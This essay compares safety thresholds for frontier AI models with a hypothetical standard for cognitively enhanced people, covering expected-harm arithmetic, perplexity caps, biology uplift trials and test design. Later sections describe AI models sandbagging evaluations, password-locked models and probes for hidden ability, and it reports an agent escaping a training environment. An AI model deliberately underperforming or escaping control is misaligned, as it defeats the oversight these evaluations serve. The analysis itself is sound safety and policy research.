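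Other companies set their thresholds differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules on cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 bases its threshold on uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a task from a given aid. The uplift must be enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's High level depends on what a model can do, so a model could reach it without adding enough expected harm to cross DeepMind's threshold.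 Anthropic never finished writing a cyber threshold and dropped the category in February 2026.

OpenAI and DeepMind both measure a model's research ability against that of people. The test in OpenAI's framework is whether a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. DeepMind's test is whether a model could do the work of any team of AI researchers at Google for about the same cost.

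If Anthropic's thresholds applied to people, some living people would cross all of them except the research threshold, which is beyond any individual. Each of the few hundred specialists with the scarce expertise could supply it. A patient microbiology lecturer could significantly help a graduate make a known weapon. A senior official at a nuclear weapons laboratory has extensive access, colleagues who rely on her and, like nearly every adult, at least a moderate capacity for subterfuge.

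A group of people could have the same effect as automated research without triggering the threshold. Anthropic counts a doubling in the pace of AI progress only if automation could plausibly explain it, and "increased headcount" is one of the explanations it excludes. If a developer hired 500 strongly enhanced researchers and they doubled the pace, new dangers would arrive just as quickly as with automation, but the developer would not have crossed its own threshold. The exclusion is partly defensible because Anthropic wants to catch the start of a loop in which better models build better models, and enhanced researchers don't create such a loop unless they also improve enhancement. A neutral rule could refer to the loop directly, so that it also applied to a group of enhanced people who were improving their own treatment.

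### Why a few hundred specialists cause little alarm

Nobody proposes to confine the specialists who could help make a new pathogen. A team that wanted their help would have to find one and persuade them. Most would refuse, and some would call the police. Anthropic hints at this by calling the expertise scarce. It would no longer be scarce if a model supplied it on request.

For harms that somebody can already cause, the number of people with the ability is a bigger concern than the highest level of ability available. If a model were as good as the best living virologist but only one person could use it, for an hour a week, the world's supply of expertise would hardly change. If instead the highest level of ability stayed the same but ten million more people reached the level of a good doctoral student in virology, far more people would be able to attempt something terrible, even though none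 of them could do anything that was impossible before.

Ability matters more at the highest levels. An enhanced virologist who could design a pathogen beyond the ability of any living expert would create a new danger, even if only one such person existed, and the same is true of an AI model. The good record of today's specialists would be weak evidence that either was safe, because no specialist has ever had that ability.

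### Expected harm as a common measure

A single measure can take both concerns into account. The harm that a step adds each year is roughly

added harm = newly able actors × share who attempt × chance of success × harm per success

Newly able actors are people who could not have caused the harm before and now might. For someone who already had a small chance, such as the competent virologist at the clinic, the third term is the increase in that chance. A model's ability mostly affects the chance of success, while its release affects the number of actors.

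The table compares an AI model with a million users and an enhancement given to a thousand people. All its numbers are invented.

| | AI model | Enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| People who receive it | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Newly able actors | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who attempt an attack each year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 20% |
| Deaths per successful attack | 100,000 | 100,000 |
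| Expected deaths per year | 200 | 200 |

Only one in a hundred users of the model counts as newly able to cause harm, because most lack a laboratory or the training to follow its advice, whereas every enhanced person counts. A tenth as many actors, each with ten times the chance of success, add the same expected harm, so a standard based only on expected harm would treat the two steps alike. A threshold based on ability would stop the enhancement first, while one based on the number of users would stop the model first.

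The result depends heavily on the share of people who attempt an attack, which nobody knows for either group. If enhanced people were half as likely as others to try, their total would fall to 100. The developer can also block attempts with safeguards, while a clinic cannot filter its clients' thoughts. If the safeguards block 90% of attempts, the model's total falls to 20.

So far the attackers have been humans using a model as an assistant. Now suppose a million copies of a model are running, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of developing a fault that makes it cause one death. If the faults are independent, about 100 copies go wrong each year, killing about 100 people. If the copies share the fault, none go wrong in most years, but about once in 10,000 years all million go wrong together. The average is still 100 deaths a year if each faulty copy still causes one death.

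That last assumption is probably wrong. When 100 copies fail, the other 999,900 can catch some of the errors and keep hospitals and power stations running, but no working copies remain when all of them fail at once. If each copy then caused ten deaths instead of one, the joint failure would kill ten million people and the average would rise to 1,000 deaths a year. A thousand people with the same individual failure rate would almost never fail together unless something linked them, such as brain implants that received the same faulty software update.

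A standard's trigger needs a limit on the worst single event as well as a measure of average harm. Most governments would care about the difference between 100 deaths every year and a million deaths once in 10,000 years, although both average 100 deaths a year. The American frontier AI laws already define catastrophe by the size of one incident.

### From expected harm to an actual threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for limits on risk itself. A regulator would set the acceptable increase in risk before anyone estimates how much a particular model adds, and companies would then set capability thresholds to stay within it. Because the regulator doesn't have to prescribe safety measures, the rule can still apply when technology changes, and companies have a reason to look for cheaper and better protections. Setting the risk limit first also suits a neutral standard, because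 the same limit can apply to people and machines even though they may reach it at quite different levels of ability.

Anterola and colleagues tried to turn harm into thresholds that outsiders could audit. For each route to harm, they multiply the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success. They subtract the harm that would happen without AI, add up the routes, and multiply the result by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. That number is 1 for access through a public online service. Restricting access to vetted customers lowers it, and publishing the weights can raise it above 1, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

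For cyberattacks, "One Safety Standard for Growing Ability in People and AI Systems" starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It then estimates how much harm public access to a model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows, which implies that full public access would add roughly $67 billion a year. The paper calls its numbers illustrative because most of the inputs are its own assumptions. The $1 billion limit comes from California's law, which applies it to a single incident, not a year's total.

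Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger based on a simulated company network that an attacker must take over in 32 steps, rather than on the dollar figures. No model released before 2026 had completed all 32. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. They would require stronger safeguards once a model that can use 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) has a completion rate distinguishable from zero. Fixing this budget matters because models succeed more often when they can work for longer.

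The statistical test in this trigger fails to stop one lucky run from tripping the gate, which is its purpose. The gate trips when the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero, and with the chosen method, a single success always puts it above zero. One success in ten, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. Requiring the lower end to exceed, say, 5% would fix this, but somebody would then have to defend the choice of 5%, an argument the rule was meant to avoid.

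Professional security testers, who are hired to break into company networks, could presumably complete the 32 steps too. This is the problem of the living expert again, but here the release multiplier can address it. One tester can attack only a few networks at a time, whereas thousands of users can direct a public model at different networks at once. For an enhancement, the multiplier would depend on how many people could get the treatment.

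For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support any number. This complicates a comparison between AI systems and enhanced biologists, because the harm people fear most from both has the least data. For automated AI research, they propose measuring AI progress instead of harm, establishing the usual trend and checking whether a new model breaks it. This is practical, but it can detect a change only after it has begun.

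### Baselines that stand still and baselines that move

Measuring uplift requires choosing a baseline. For new biological weapons, Anthropic asks what a team could do with the model that would otherwise require a leading specialist, and suggests in a footnote imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's framework compares a novice who has a model's help with one who has only the tools available in 2021.

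Fixing a date prevents small yearly increases from adding up to more than the limit. The clinic in the example could treat a new group of 1,000 people every year, with each group adding 200 expected deaths per year. The legal limit is an increase of 500. If the regulator compares each group with the year before, the increase is always 200 and the clinic never breaks the limit, even though the total reaches 4,000 after 20 years. If the regulator compares every group with the year before the clinic opened, the limit stops the clinic in the third year, when the total would reach 600. The same would happen with a series of AI models that were each slightly more helpful than the last.

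A fixed baseline becomes outdated. Suppose that by 2035 every hospital can make a vaccine against a new virus within a week. The expertise that was dangerous in 2023 would then be much less dangerous, but a gate based only on the 2023 comparison would still close. Regulators should therefore update the estimate of harm when defences improve, but keep 2023 as the starting point for counting able people.

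OpenAI has proposed a limit that would move with people's abilities. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman ask AI companies to agree on common limits. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, quotes the two principles: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and going past each threshold should require "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

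Human enhancement would then raise the limit on AI capability. If the rule allowed AI to be 50 points above people on some shared scale, and a treatment raised people by 30 points, developers could build systems 30 points more capable than before. The rationale is sensible, because Altman and Brockman want people to stay in control, and more able people can probably supervise more able machines. Constantin reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

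But the argument works only for risks that better supervision reduces. An enhanced terrorist with a stronger model is more dangerous than an ordinary terrorist with a weaker one, so the ceiling for misuse should stay the same or even fall. It is also unclear whose enhancement should count toward raising the ceiling. A thousand enhanced supervisors might keep a powerful system under control while it could still manipulate everyone else as easily as before. An AI company could even pay for its supervisors' enhancement to raise its own ceiling.

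The limit's effect also depends on whether people may use AI while their abilities are being measured. If they may, every stronger model makes people more capable and so raises the ceiling for the next model, which means the limit no longer constrains AI. If they may not, the clause about human abilities will have little effect for a long time, because children from embryos selected today will not be supervising AI systems until the 2040s at the earliest, and no known treatment makes working adults much more capable.

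The proposal's principle is to tie limits to supervision, so a limit could be strict if supervision stayed poor. But Constantin found no initial limit in the proposal, no one appointed to check compliance and no penalty for a breach. Downes considers it a fancy way of declaring that there are no limits, which is a fair description of the proposal so far but too harsh on the principle.

### Perplexity and its missing human counterpart

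To measure how capable a model is, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which Altman and Brockman call their "closest approximation of model IQ". *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) defines it as a measure of a model's surprise at real data. A language model reads a text it has not seen before and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its perplexity is

perplexity = exp(−average of ln q)

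where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. If the probability rises to one half, the perplexity falls to 2. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which they also call pretraining loss.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* a week before Altman and Brockman's post. He argues that AI methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. If so, better prediction should come before new abilities that nobody has thought to test for. He expects transformative new abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI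 proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes this passage in full. Under his proposal, developers would agree on a limit and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone.

Pachocki also published log-perplexities for 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of the company's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. An annual limit on computing operations could miss such a change if better algorithms caused it.

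Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, because it measures only the first stage of training. It does not capture progress from the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and developers reward good results.

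In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that in Kaplan's figures, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 have roughly the same loss but score 127 and 149 on a combined capability scale. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026) reports that o1, another reasoning model, scored 142.5 with almost the same loss as GPT-4o, while GPT-4.5 scored only 137 with a lower loss than o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

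Kaplan also argues that a company could easily make its loss look worse without making its model weaker. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity because it assigns zero probability to some real text, but it could still be very capable. Kaplan also worries that a limit on the first stage would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may carry a higher risk of misalignment. According to Phoenix, Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice environments contributed to some recent incidents.

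A limit on loss still has some value, despite the strong objections to it. Ivanov examined 19 reasoning models with public weights and found that, at a fixed perplexity, their capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best such models overall. The rate at fixed perplexity was therefore 52% of the overall rate, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies' private models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure it would, particularly if companies under a cap put all their effort into the later stages of training.

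Comparisons between companies must also account for how their models split text into tokens. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models have the same total surprise, 60, on a passage, but one splits it into 75 tokens and the other into 100. Their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 0.6, so the second looks far more advanced. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to correct, and Ivanov corrected for it.

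No correction of this kind makes perplexity fit people. A person's schooling can't be separated from what she learned by practice and reward, so there is no first stage to measure. Researchers can still ask people to predict text. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a passage to estimate how predictable English is. When researchers tried a similar test with whole tokens in 2022, people did worse than even small language models, which could not have run a laboratory or broken into a company's network. By this measure, a leading virologist is less capable than a harmless program, and a limit on perplexity could not distinguish an ordinary virologist from an enhanced one.

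The comparison with IQ doesn't help either, because an IQ score shows where someone ranks among people of the same age. Test publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they revise the test, so if everyone gained 30 points, the average would return to 100 at the next revision. A limit on AI "relative to people" needs tasks that both can attempt, scored on a scale that stays the same when either improves. The extra measures Kaplan suggests are closer to this. They include a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Evaluators could look for a version of each in an enhanced person.

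### When others will go ahead anyway

Every trigger so far concerns the harm a step adds, and a developer can reply that its step adds very little. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems' risks are lower in view of those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". When it relies on this argument while the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain the benefits of going ahead and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. OpenAI's framework also allows for marginal risk. Google DeepMind makes the related point that its precautions will protect society only if other developers take similar ones.

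The argument is sometimes arithmetically correct. Suppose five laboratories have each built the model in the table, and the same 10,000 people would become able to do harm whichever model they used. Once four laboratories have released their models, the fifth release adds almost no risk. But each laboratory can truthfully say this about its own model if the other four release theirs. The five marginal risks then add up to about zero, while the five releases together cause 200 expected deaths a year. A regulator who looked only at marginal risk would approve every release and never identify the source of the deaths.

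The companies themselves also influence whether something happens "unavoidably". Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, criticise AI companies and some safety organisations for promoting risk tolerances skewed by a supposed arms race. Writing about military AI, they describe weakened thresholds as a self-fulfilling prophecy and argue that foundation models should meet the established standards for safety-critical systems. Their criticism is strongest when a company cites what a rival might release next year, because the rival may be racing for the same reason. It is weaker when the rival's weights are already on thousands of computers, because the company can't remove them.

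Some evidence suggests that companies can stop while others continue. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the company described the competitive disadvantage as real. In its policy, Anthropic also makes a promise that works in the opposite direction from the marginal-risk argument. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model has contained catastrophic risk, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own models until it does.

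The clinic can make the marginal-risk argument by saying that its clients would otherwise go to a rival abroad. If 300 of its 1,000 clients would, the clinic adds 700 enhanced people to the world and 140 expected deaths a year, instead of 200. Even those figures may be too low. If the foreign clinic has a waiting list, each client who stays home frees a place for someone else, and the total rises by the full 1,000. A downloadable model has no waiting list, so once one is available, a second model of equal ability makes few additional people dangerous. The marginal-risk argument will therefore often be stronger for a laboratory than for a clinic. This difference comes from how supply works, and a neutral standard may take it into account.

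The clinic could also claim that it screens its clients more carefully than its rival, much as Anthropic argues that the most careful developers should stay at the frontier. Medical regulators generally reject such reasoning at the approval stage. In the United States, they don't approve a drug on the grounds that pharmacies in another country already sell it, or that its maker is more responsible than a foreign competitor.

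A neutral standard could accept the argument from either applicant under strict conditions. The alternative would have to exist already, reach the same people, and not depend on what the applicant does. The regulator would also have to count the total that all applicants had added since a fixed date, so that five releases that each looked harmless could not pass one at a time. A laboratory could then rely on a rival's published weights, but not on its plans. The clinic could subtract the clients who would certainly have gone abroad, provided nobody else took their places there.

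## Testing what a mind can do

Any estimate of added harm must include the probability that an attempt succeeds. Nobody can let real attackers try, so dangerous-capability evaluations use harmless substitutes, and most disputes about the results are about how good those substitutes are.

### One evaluation, step by step

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, shows how this works. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model. Fable and Mythos are the same model, with looser safeguards on Mythos for vetted users. The card assesses whether the model had crossed the policy's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

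The work starts from a threat model, a description of who might do harm and how. In this case, the threat is a well-funded team that lacks only a world-leading specialist. The team's project would be long and could fail at many points, so a model that only answered exam questions well might not help much.

Evaluators then choose proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that call for similar skills. In one, the model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an experiment that isn't explained to it. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. Dyno Therapeutics, which supplied the task, has never published the sequences, so no model can have memorised them. In another exercise, teams of biologists had 16 hours with the model to plan how to defend a crop against an imaginary engineered fungus.

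The next step is to draw out the model's full ability, because a weak test can make any model look safe. For the sessions with experts, Anthropic mostly used an earlier version of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. On the RNA task, the finished model made eight attempts, each with two hours of computer time and a million tokens. In a variant, it also received eight graded reports from an older model's attempts, along with 24 hours and two million tokens, and it improved on every measure. The gain may have come from the reports or from the extra time, but either way, the basic test understated what a patient user could get from the model.

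Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology, who had been told to spend no more than two or three hours on the task. The model scored above the 75th percentile of this group at design and above the 90th at prediction. One of its eight attempts at prediction beat the best human.

Even so, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the threshold, relying mainly on experts who had worked with it. They scored its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give. The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third chemist gave it 0. Reviewers found that the model presented guesses as figures, made errors of a factor of ten, and kept returning to the same design however they asked.

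The crop exercise points the other way. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three had only general microbiologists, yet the graders could not reliably tell whose plans were whose. The best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Generalists who do a specialist's work with a model's help are close to what the threshold describes. But every team had the model, so nobody can tell how the generalists would have done alone. (Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it.)

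Anthropic held its conclusion "with some uncertainty" and restricted the model's help with biology more tightly than the conclusion required. In June, it had already called the same conclusion about Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models. Anthropic reached the same conclusion in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, three weeks after the card for Mythos 5.1. It did so again in November for Mythos 5.2, although graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

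Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the November verdict but asks what higher number would have changed it. That is a fair complaint. Models have now passed several of the marks Anthropic set for the automated tests, and Anthropic treats passing them as an inconclusive early warning. The decision then depends on a small panel's opinion, with no score fixed in advance. If a regulator barred an enhanced biologist from her field on that basis, she would have good grounds for appeal.

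### Novices in a real laboratory

Anthropic's evaluators mostly studied plans and predictions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied what people could do at a laboratory bench with a model's help.

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of experience in the relevant techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. The participants worked alone on five tasks for four hours a day over eight weeks. Together, the tasks modeled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included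 irrelevant ones. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better on some smaller measures. More of them succeeded at growing human cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance), and a larger share reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

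The main result is easy to overinterpret because it rests on nine successes. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models are also now old, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to one. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build.

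The trial measured people who had a model to consult against similar people who did not. In a weak sense it was already a test of enhanced humans, because the definition of uplift does not require the aid to be software. The sense is weak because the aid stayed outside the person. Participants could use it only during study hours and on the study's devices, and it logged every question. A biologist whose own mind has improved can use the improvement anywhere and at any time, without leaving researchers a record of her thoughts.

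The trial also found that, in the group without AI, people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells (odds ratio 1.95). This is a correlation in a small group, not a treatment effect, but it suggests that reasoning ability matters even in work that seems to depend on manual skill.

### The same trial with a treatment in place of a chatbot

A regulator could test the imaginary clinic's treatment in almost the same steps. The threat model would be the same team with the same vacancy, and the examiners would ask whether a treated biologist could fill it. She could attempt Dyno's RNA task in the same two or three hours, and they could compare her result with those of the same 57 people. To draw out her full ability, they would let her prepare and sleep, pay her for good results, and allow her the AI tools she would have at work. Equally able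 biologists given a placebo would have the same tools.

This trial would be better blinded than the original. Hong and colleagues could not hide from participants whether they had a chatbot, but a volunteer given a pill may not know whether it is real, at least until she notices a strong effect.

It would also have to be larger. Suppose the treatment doubled the rate of completing the core tasks from 6.6% to 13.2%. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting this would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Counting the steps each person completes would reduce the number needed, because a pass-or-fail result leaves out partial progress.

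A more awkward problem is that a trial of a permanent treatment creates the people it was meant to screen for. A developer can leave a dangerous model on a locked server, but if a treatment turns out to produce exceptional weapon designers, the trial has already produced 320 of them, and they have returned to ordinary life. It would be sensible to start with weak or reversible versions and stop when scores begin to rise. Even that isn't possible for embryo selection, because the results arrive two decades after the choice.

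### What an IQ score can and can't tell the examiner

An IQ test takes an hour or two. Scores correlate at about 0.5 with school grades and, in recent estimates, closer to 0.3 with job performance. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in job performance. The rest comes from knowledge, practice, persistence, luck and other factors. IQ tests don't measure whether a person knows how to keep cells alive or what she wants to do with her intelligence.

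A strongly enhanced person would also be beyond the range the test can measure. Test publishers set the scale from the spread of scores in a sample of people, typically about 2,000 adults for a leading test. In a sample of 2,200, about three people should score above 145 and probably nobody above 160 (the expected number is 0.07). Publishers therefore have to extrapolate a score of 160 from people who scored lower. If the clinic raised a virologist's score from 130 to 180, she would be at a level reached by about one person in 20 million, and no publisher has had enough such people to check what that score means. She would have answered every question correctly long before reaching 180, so the test could not distinguish her from someone more able.

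AI evaluators have reached the same ceiling. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 its 38 hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability without harder ones. Evaluators can write harder problems for people too, but someone has to know the right answers, or at least recognise them. The RNA task avoids this problem because a laboratory can measure how well a sequence works without anyone understanding why.

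### Whether one score can mean the same thing in people and machines

Even within its range, a test compares two groups fairly only if it has measurement invariance, meaning that the same score reflects the same ability in both. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a definition from 1993. If X is a score, F is the distribution of scores, and g is a group, then for every level of ability y

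F(X | ability = y, group = g) = F(X | ability = y)

Once the examiner knows someone's ability, in other words, learning which group they belong to should not change the scores the examiner expects.

This can fail between two groups of humans. Suppose an examiner uses a memory task as a sign of general reasoning, and that for ordinary people

score = 10 + 2 × reasoning + noise

Suppose a drug improves memory and nothing else, as methylphenidate seems roughly to do. For people on the drug, the 10 becomes 14. Someone on the drug with a reasoning level of 0 then scores the same as an ordinary person with a level of 2, so the examiner will greatly overestimate her reasoning. A treatment with the opposite profile would hide a real gain. Examiners would therefore have to recheck the test for each kind of enhancement, even though every test-taker was human.

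Sühr and colleagues argue that the problem is worse for AI, because developers of human tests calibrate them on people. They compare using such tests on language models to taking a robot's pulse with a heart monitor, which may well display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Mythos 5.1, for example, scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology that includes images, while human experts averaged 0.22. Colleagues would expect a virologist with that score to notice a dose that was wrong by a factor of ten, but the model often didn't notice such errors until someone challenged it.

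The pattern of abilities also differs between people and AI models. When people take many kinds of test, a single general factor usually explains 40% to 60% of the differences between them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one factor explained 90% of the differences among 19 models on five benchmarks, and *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found 66% in a larger set of models. Some of this gap may come from the choice of models. Testing small, old models alongside large, new ones is like testing six-year-olds alongside professors, where one factor would also explain nearly all the differences in scores.

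People and models also do not always find the same questions hard. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models often preserve much of the human order of difficulty, though this varies widely between subjects, but that they are far off on the absolute level of difficulty. In one case, the typical error was 1.90, when the questions' difficulty ranged only from −2 to 2.

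A shared battery of tasks that measured "intelligence" in both people and AI systems would therefore probably fail the definition. A safety gate needs only an estimate of how likely a mind is to complete something dangerous, not a measure of how clever it is, and it can use tasks whose results can be checked in the world. For example, a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) either has the intended sequence or doesn't, whoever assembled it. A single cut-off works only if the same score predicts the same chance of success for each group. If people who score 60 on a planning exercise succeed at the bench one time in five, and people assisted by a model that scores 60 succeed one time in fifty, the gate should use a different cut-off for each. Nobody has the data to set those cut-offs yet. The way to get it is to run trials like that of Hong and colleagues, using harmless viruses.

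### What examiners may do to each

METR's review of Mythos 5.1 is an example of the access an outsider can have to an AI system. METR (2026) had ten working days with the model, could read its reasoning, and received its scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic also answered a questionnaire and made a staff member available for an interview. Anthropic, like OpenAI, had a say in the summary that METR published.

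No human candidate would sit 212 tests. People tire, and they typically gain four or five points when they retake an IQ test, without becoming more intelligent. A model's first seven attempts at the RNA task don't affect its eighth unless the evaluator gives it the notes. Repetition also uncovers rare successes. If a mind can do something once in a hundred tries, a single test will usually miss it, while 300 tests have a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

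People can also leave a test. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, everyone gave written consent and could withdraw while still being paid for the time they had spent. Of the 153 participants, 25 stopped early or missed too many sessions. If the trial had been a screening, the people with the most to hide would have been the most likely to leave. A person also has a claim to privacy over her medical records and brain scans, while nobody asks a model's permission before examining its internal activity. Even with consent, a brain scan cannot show whether someone knows how to grow a virus.

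People are easier to test than AI models in some ways. A person stays the same after the test, whereas Anthropic's experts mostly examined an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 than the one it released, and suspected that the earlier version's weaknesses were somewhat worse. An examiner can also look at a person's degrees, papers and former colleagues. And because an AI model may have millions of users, somebody will eventually find a way of using it that the evaluators missed.

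### Deliberately scoring low

A candidate who will lose something by doing well has a reason to do badly. AI researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Clinical psychologists have dealt with it for decades in patients who exaggerate an injury for compensation, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains their best-known test. The patient answers a series of two-option questions. Someone who can't remember the answers will guess and get about half right. On 50 questions, an honest guesser has about a 1 in 300 chance of getting 15 or fewer right. A patient who scores that low almost certainly knows the answers and is avoiding them.

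Looking for scores below chance failed to expose small language models that researchers had told to underperform. The models mostly drifted towards answers in particular positions on the list rather than systematically avoiding the right ones. The test would probably also fail with an enhanced virologist, because she could hide her improvement by matching her score from before the treatment, which wouldn't be below chance.

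More capable models seem better at lowering their scores to a chosen level. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers measured models on a broad knowledge test and then told them to hit a lower target. Models that reasoned well and followed instructions closely were more susceptible. The experiment shows that models can sandbag when told to, but not whether they would choose to. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, although the version without refusal training still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks. Anthropic also found the model unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, so finding no sign of sandbagging there is somewhat weaker evidence than it used to be.

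*Propensities Please* (2026) notes that underperformance is hard to spot because nobody may know the true level of ability. Its test gives a model the same easy, harmless questions twice, once on their own and once under a note that describes them as part of a "Research Sabotage Assessment Battery", which doesn't exist. If the model scores lower with the note, it is holding back.

This would work on people. An examiner could give volunteers similar puzzles on two occasions, describing one set as a hiring test and the other as a screening for dangerous ability. An ethics board would have to approve the deception, and the method would stop working once volunteers talked to each other. It could fail on models for a similar reason, since a later model may read about the fictional battery in its training data.

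Other methods have no human counterpart. Researchers can add random noise to a model's weights, which sometimes brings back an ability the model was suppressing. They also train "password-locked" models, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase, and practise recovering the hidden skill. Probes that look for deception in a model's internal activity are less dependable. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), the probes give varying results between models and carry over poorly from one kind of deception to another.

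The organisation running the test can also sandbag, by making little effort to bring out the subject's full ability. The clinic wants low scores on the regulator's safety tests and high scores in its advertising, so a regulator who compares the two will notice the difference. AI developers also advertise high scores, but rarely on weapons tasks, so the comparison is less useful there.

### Equal evidence from unequal tests

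Examiners can't test a person and a model the same way, so a neutral standard has to equalise something other than the procedure. The best candidate is the chance of wrongly passing a dangerous mind. Regulators would set one limit on that chance for both people and models, and examiners would use whatever methods each kind of mind allows to get below it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the methods might differ. Suppose the standard tolerates at most a 10% chance that anyone succeeds at some dangerous task in a year. Users of an AI model will make 10,000 attempts, and an enhanced person, if she tries at all, will make two. The model's chance of success per attempt must then be below about 1 in 100,000, while hers can be as high as 5%. If a mind fails every one of n honest, independent tests, the examiner can be 95% confident that its chance of success is below about 3/n.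 The examiner would therefore need to see the model fail nearly 300,000 tests without a single success, and the person about 60.

Sixty long tests are too many for one person, who would be exhausted and much better at the task by the end. But 60 people who have had the same treatment can take one test each, as in an ordinary clinical trial. Much of the evidence about enhancement can therefore come from testing the treatment rather than every client. However, people vary, whereas every copy of a model has the same weights, so a trial in which the average client stays harmless could still miss one who was brilliant to begin with. For this reason, someone applying to work with dangerous pathogens might need her own test.

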